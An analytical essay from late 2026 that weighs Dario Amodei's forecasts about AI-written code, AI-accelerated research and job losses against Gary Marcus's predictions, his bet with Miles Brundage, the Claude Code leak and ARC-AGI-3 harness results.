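If engineers write the same 100 lines as before and AI adds 900, AI's share of the code is 90%. If each AI line is worth as much as a human one, output has risen tenfold. That is presumably how Amodei arrived at his remark to Benioff, quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic CEO says 90% of code written by teams at the company*, that engineers with Claude writing 90% of the code "end up being 10 times more productive". But if each AI line is worth only a tenth as much, the 900 lines add the equivalent of 90 human lines, so output is 1.9 times what it was, even though AI's share is still 90%.

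The extra lines are probably worth less. AI makes code so easy to produce that people ask for things they would never have bothered to write, such as a polished viewer for one experiment's results. For this reason Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive. AI also tends to take more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, changes made with AI allowed had between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. The developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about as much. The slowdown is out of date, because the tools of 2026 are far stronger, but the gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured is still a reason to be wary of engineers' own estimates.

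An engineer who spends half the day coding and the other half on design, meetings and review can at most double her output if AI speeds up only the coding. The share of code written by AI also stops being informative as it nears 100%. Cherny submitted 22 changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude, but that share doesn't measure how much work he put into asking for the changes and checking them.

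### Research speed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The share of code written by AI matters much less to Amodei's larger forecast than whether AI is speeding up AI development, which was his reason in January 2026 for expecting powerful AI soon. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to find out whether it was. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount.

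METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

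This is the best evidence so far that AI-written code has really sped up development, but it has two weaknesses. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, which are the ones AI is best at. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. But one year of data with an interval that wide is consistent with many different extrapolations.

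Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so AI made roughly one in eight by itself.

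Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible if AI's help is only keeping progress steady as each new gain gets harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have spoken more loosely in an interview than his researchers did in their report. The report deserves more weight because it included numbers and went against Google's interest in appearing to progress quickly.

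Anthropic may have sped up because its staff use coding agents more heavily, or the two companies' indexes may not be comparable. Outsiders can't tell which, because the labs share no common measure. A doubling at one lab would still be far short of tenfold.

### Jobs

In *The AI Coding Prediction Everyone Got Wrong*, a clip from Patel's podcast, Amodei described the steps between AI-written code and lost jobs. In his account, AI writes 90% of the code, then all of it, then does engineers' tasks from end to end, and demand for engineers falls by 90% only as the final step. He also said that companies such as Anthropic had reached the first step within the three to six months he had forecast, which does not fit Redwood's estimate.

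At Davos in January 2026, Amodei put a date on models doing software engineering end to end. *AI Will Replace Programmers. Are You Sure About That?* (Fedor, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we might be 6 to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. That window closes in January 2027. In December 2026, people were still needed for 88% of code changes at DeepMind, so "most" looked out of reach there, and "all" certainly did. Because Amodei said "might", he can't strictly be wrong, but this forecast was heading for a worse miss than the one about 90% of the code, because it covered engineers' work as a whole and not only writing code.

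Amodei's forecast for office work in general runs until May 2030. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later he had become more open to the opposite possibility, according to Fortune (2026). When something gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that total spending on it rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. If that happens with software or legal advice, there could be more work for people too, though perhaps not soon enough for those who lose their jobs first.

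That April, Marcus (2026) replied to the warnings with *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)*. His best point was that AI may do part of someone's work well and still be unable to do the whole job. He cited the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents adequately completed fewer than 4.5% of a set of jobs that people can do entirely over the internet. He also cited research by Amodei's own company, Anthropic, which had found that actual use of AI in fields such as finance and architecture was a small fraction of what it thought possible. He suspected that many employers blamed AI for layoffs caused by weak finances or earlier overhiring.

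The employment data have so far favoured Marcus. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Fortune, 2026). Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often give to Claude than among other workers. Overall unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), and would have to more than double to reach the bottom of Amodei's range. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. If Marcus is right that employers use AI as an excuse for layoffs, the true number is lower.

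Unemployment is a poor measure of the forecast about entry-level jobs, however, because a company can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. An earlier study by Anthropic's economists, which Briefly summarised, found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but hiring of younger workers in them had slowed. Nolan noted that openings for entry-level software engineers had fallen as AI wrote more of the code, but that other causes might explain the drop. The slowdown is far smaller than half of all entry-level jobs, but it is the only change in the data in the direction Amodei forecast.

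## Marcus's own forecasts and his explanation of coding agents

Marcus has made dated forecasts of his own since at least Christmas Day 2022, when he published seven predictions about GPT-4. His longest list, *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, has seventeen forecasts marked as high confidence, six as medium and two as low. He was highly confident that AGI would not arrive in 2025, whereas Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by that year. Marcus also expected hallucinations (facts that a model makes up) and reasoning errors to persist, and AI agents to be "endlessly hyped" but far from reliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases".

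A year later Marcus counted sixteen of the seventeen as correct. He did not say which one was wrong, and he left the eight less confident forecasts out of the count. The score is believable, but many of the forecasts were easy. In nine of the seventeen, he predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits or the lack of American regulation. The forecast about agents was riskier, but it came true only if programming counts as a very narrow use case.

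Forecasts that something won't happen this year also tend to come true whether or not the forecaster understands the subject. If AGI had a 15% chance of arriving in any given year, someone who predicted each year for five years that it wouldn't arrive would have a 44% chance of being right every time.

His next forecast, "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)", covers the years Amodei had named. Marcus doubted that many people would publicly disagree with it. Amodei partly disagreed in January 2026, when he gave powerful AI "a decent chance" of arriving within one to two years. Marcus also expected his 2026 forecasts to be less accurate than those for 2025, because researchers had become more open to ideas other than LLMs, which made real progress more likely.

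### Outside checks on his record

Marcus judged his seven main forecasts for 2024 to be "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3 model. He admitted other mistakes, writing that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who kept giving OpenAI money.

At Marcus's request, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, scored the same seven forecasts and gave them a total of 3.25 points. Habryka wrote out the opposite of each forecast and asked which version better described what had happened. He gave Marcus full marks for predicting price wars and no robust cure for hallucinations, and most of a point for predicting that AI companies would have little protection from competitors. Marcus had expected seven to ten models at GPT-4's level. Habryka counted more than twenty and gave him about a third of a point. He gave Marcus almost nothing for predicting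 no massive advance, modest lasting corporate adoption and modest profits.

This method catches vague forecasts, but the result depends on how the critic words the opposite. Marcus wrote "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". Habryka left the part in parentheses out of his opposite, and he counted o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, as a massive advance. Marcus replied that GPT-5 was his explicit yardstick and had not appeared, even though almost everyone had thought it was imminent. He has a point, because a prediction market in January 2024 gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of arriving that year. Habryka conceded that one could defend a score of four, or at a stretch five.

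The largest check, Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, covers 474 posts from May 2022 onwards. Goldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT extract 2,218 claims and grade them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. He concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that could be checked, and most accurate when he was specific and technical. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, Goldblatt said that the models graded 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted.

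Those percentages are weak evidence of Marcus's skill as a forecaster. Goldblatt conceded that the Claude grades came with no reasoning or sources, and that having language models judge claims about language models is circular. No person checked the verdicts. Readers found that many of the "supported" claims were banal or matters of opinion, such as a remark that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand.

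Benjamin Todd made a different complaint in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. In 2020 Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and presented the failures as a sign that the field should consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3, a larger model of much the same kind, solved most of them within two years. Marcus then listed fifteen problems that GPT-3 failed, and GPT-4 solved most of those a year later. He had attached no dates to these lists, so they were not failed forecasts.

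### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's firmest forecast is a bet with written resolution criteria. He made it on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks and agreed that AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence that the "general" in AGI had been achieved. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

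Brundage breaks even when his chance of winning, *p*, satisfies 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who puts Brundage's chances below 91%, including someone who thinks Brundage will probably win. As the two men pointed out in an update, the odds are evidence of Brundage's confidence but hardly of Marcus's. Both also pledged to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner gains control over where all $22,000 goes, but this doesn't change the break-even point.

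On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early forecast from 54 people gave Brundage only 17%.

A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, which the two men put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Nobody needs to have done the task already. A single system need not do all the tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The verdicts below are rough, and those on films, novels, biographies and legal briefs are based on models' general abilities rather than on tests that match the bet's wording.

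| Task | December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Plausibly met | Models can process long videos; inventing details is the main risk |
| Read a new novel and answer questions beyond the literal text | Probably met | Whole novels fit in a model's working memory |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality | Plausibly met | The bet rules out only "obvious" hallucinations |
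| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Plausibly met | AI learns unfamiliar puzzle games well; "almost any" is broader |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Plausibly met | Software can look up every case that a brief cites |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | Probably not met | Length is easy now, but reliable freedom from bugs is not |
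| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Not met | No recognised example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not met | No recognised example |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Not met, arguable in mathematics | People still choose the problems |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into computer-checkable form | Probably feasible | AI has done this for much longer proofs |

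Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. That may be right if success means a demonstration that the judges have accepted, but it is much harder to defend under the bet's standard, which is feasibility.

The programming task is much stricter than it looks. If bugs occur independently at a steady rate of one per 1,000 lines, a 10,000-line program would contain ten on average and have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none. To have a 90% chance of writing a bug-free program of that length, an AI could average only about one bug per 95,000 lines. It would also have to work from a plain-language description or conversation with a non-expert, without gluing existing libraries together. Judges would struggle to confirm a success, because testing can't show that no bugs remain. If they read "bug-free"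 as "working well enough that a customer wouldn't complain", Brundage's chances improve a lot.

The proof task looks better for Marcus. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, the bettors agreed that the AI would have to convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of them successfully, into a form a computer can check. Each proof would rely only on results that are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics or that could be proved from those libraries in a limited number of extra pages.

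Claude agents took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026, and it was the first complete version that a computer could check. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had done the same in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of an important class of algebraic structures. The human proof of that theorem runs to about 15,000 pages.

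These proofs are far longer than anything in an ordinary paper, but neither project was the 20-paper test. Each team chose one famous target and concentrated on it, while the bet requires 20 successes out of 20. An AI that converts 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time, and it would need to convert nearly 97% to have a 50% chance. It helps that an agent can keep trying until the checking software accepts the proof. But the software can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, so a person still has to read the statement. Published proofs also contain mistakes. Axiom's agents found several, most of them minor, and the judges would have to decide whether a repaired proof counts.

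Brundage can lose two tasks and still win. If those are the Pulitzer and the Oscar, he needs all eight others, including bug-free programs and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Even with a 90% chance on each of the eight, he would win only 43% of the time if the outcomes were independent. They probably aren't independent, since a better model would help with all of them, so his chance would be somewhat higher. But 90% is generous for bug-free code, and Marcus was still the favourite in December 2026, with more than a year to go.

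### What the leaked code shows about Claude Code

In spring 2026 Marcus offered an explanation of AI's progress in programming that, if correct, would make that progress a success for his own theory. His evidence came from an accidental leak. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 31 March that Anthropic had exposed about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. The leaked code was the harness, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to work in. It did not include the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

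Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published that April, that Claude Code was that advance and was "NOT a pure LLM". He pointed to the file print.ts, which he described as a 3,167-line kernel that does pattern matching. It consists largely of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep, inside a loop that follows fixed instructions. He wrote that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once. He concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

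Marcus (2026) repeated the argument on X in May, counting 53 symbolic tools in Claude Code and calling its success "complete vindication" of what he had said since 2001.

Marcus is right that Claude Code is more than an LLM. Nolan also reported that at least some of its abilities come from the harness. A model that can run a program, read the error message and try again will fix more bugs than one that can't. If neurosymbolic AI means any combination of a neural network with explicit programs, Claude Code qualifies.

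But that definition covers almost every commercial AI product. Programmers write IF-THEN rules to handle lost connections, missing files and users who press cancel, so a count of 486 branches doesn't show that any of them does the reasoning. In classical symbolic AI, people wrote the knowledge and the reasoning into the rules, whereas in a coding agent the harness runs the tools and the model mostly decides what the program should look like and why it failed. Marcus himself called Claude Code's symbolic part "a mess". One commenter in the Hacker News discussion accepted that agents are neurosymbolic but argued that without the LLM they would be little more than old-fashioned expert systems.

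Marcus also applies the label freely. In another post on X, he called Anthropic's Mythos "probably neurosymbolic." If every successful system is classed as neurosymbolic, no system's success can be evidence against his theory.

Source code can't provide the evidence his claim about scaling needs. Someone would have to change the model and the harness one at a time, keeping the other fixed.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of the harness

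The closest thing to that experiment is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026 to test whether AI can learn unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but frontier models scored under 1% at launch. The score depends on how efficiently a player uses moves compared with a human baseline, not just on whether the player finishes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

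ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same minimal harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. OpenAI found that this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it.

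ARC Prize later added a second official setup, called a provider adapter, with the same two features. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, give results for both setups.

| Model | Standard setup | With retained reasoning and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
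| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness added about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and 48 to Gemini 4 Argon's. The gap also depends on reasoning effort. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% with the adapter.

The model matters at least as much as the harness. On the standard setup, scores rose from under 1% in March to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% when it kept its reasoning, while GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the test with the same kind of help. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on a semi-private set. Even so, The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role.

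The standard setup also changed slightly. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation reworded its default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. Opus 4.8 led at the time with 1.5%. Because memory matters so much on this test, the new wording may explain some of the later rise, but probably not most of it.

The adapter's 30 points are also poor evidence for symbolic rules. The adapter improves the model's memory by letting it keep its own reasoning. It contains no rules about the games and does not reason about them.

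Better evidence for Marcus comes from systems that write code. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, whose small open-source LLM played each game by writing and running Python programs. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the competition with 72.56%, which is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 jumped from 30.16% to 99.95% with Strands' own harness, although Strands was promoting its product. These results suggest that good tools can do much to make up for a model's smaller size, at least in small games with fixed rules.

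Marcus found more support in Astra's notes. The model recorded the state of each game in a compact algebraic shorthand, with rules for how objects moved and what each control did. He called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because he had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. The notes support his view that such models are useful. But Astra devised the notation itself during play, which is a problem for the view that engineers have to build the symbols in.

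None of this isolates the effect of scaling. A better model may have had more computation, better data, a new training method or all three, and Marcus complained with good reason that outsiders know little about how Astra works. The ARC-AGI-3 results roughly separate the model's effect from its harness's, but they can't show how much of the model's improvement came from size. They also concern puzzle games, so to test the claim about Claude Code, someone would have to run old and new models on the same programming jobs, with and without Claude Code's harness.

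Marcus does not think a harness is enough to reach AGI. He describes neurosymbolic AI as the first of four steps he set out in 2020, with richer knowledge, reasoning and models of the world still to come. In his September post on Astra, he called the robustness of its world models "THE key question" and suspected there would be "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Two months later, Epoch AI's results for Astra's successor bore out that suspicion.
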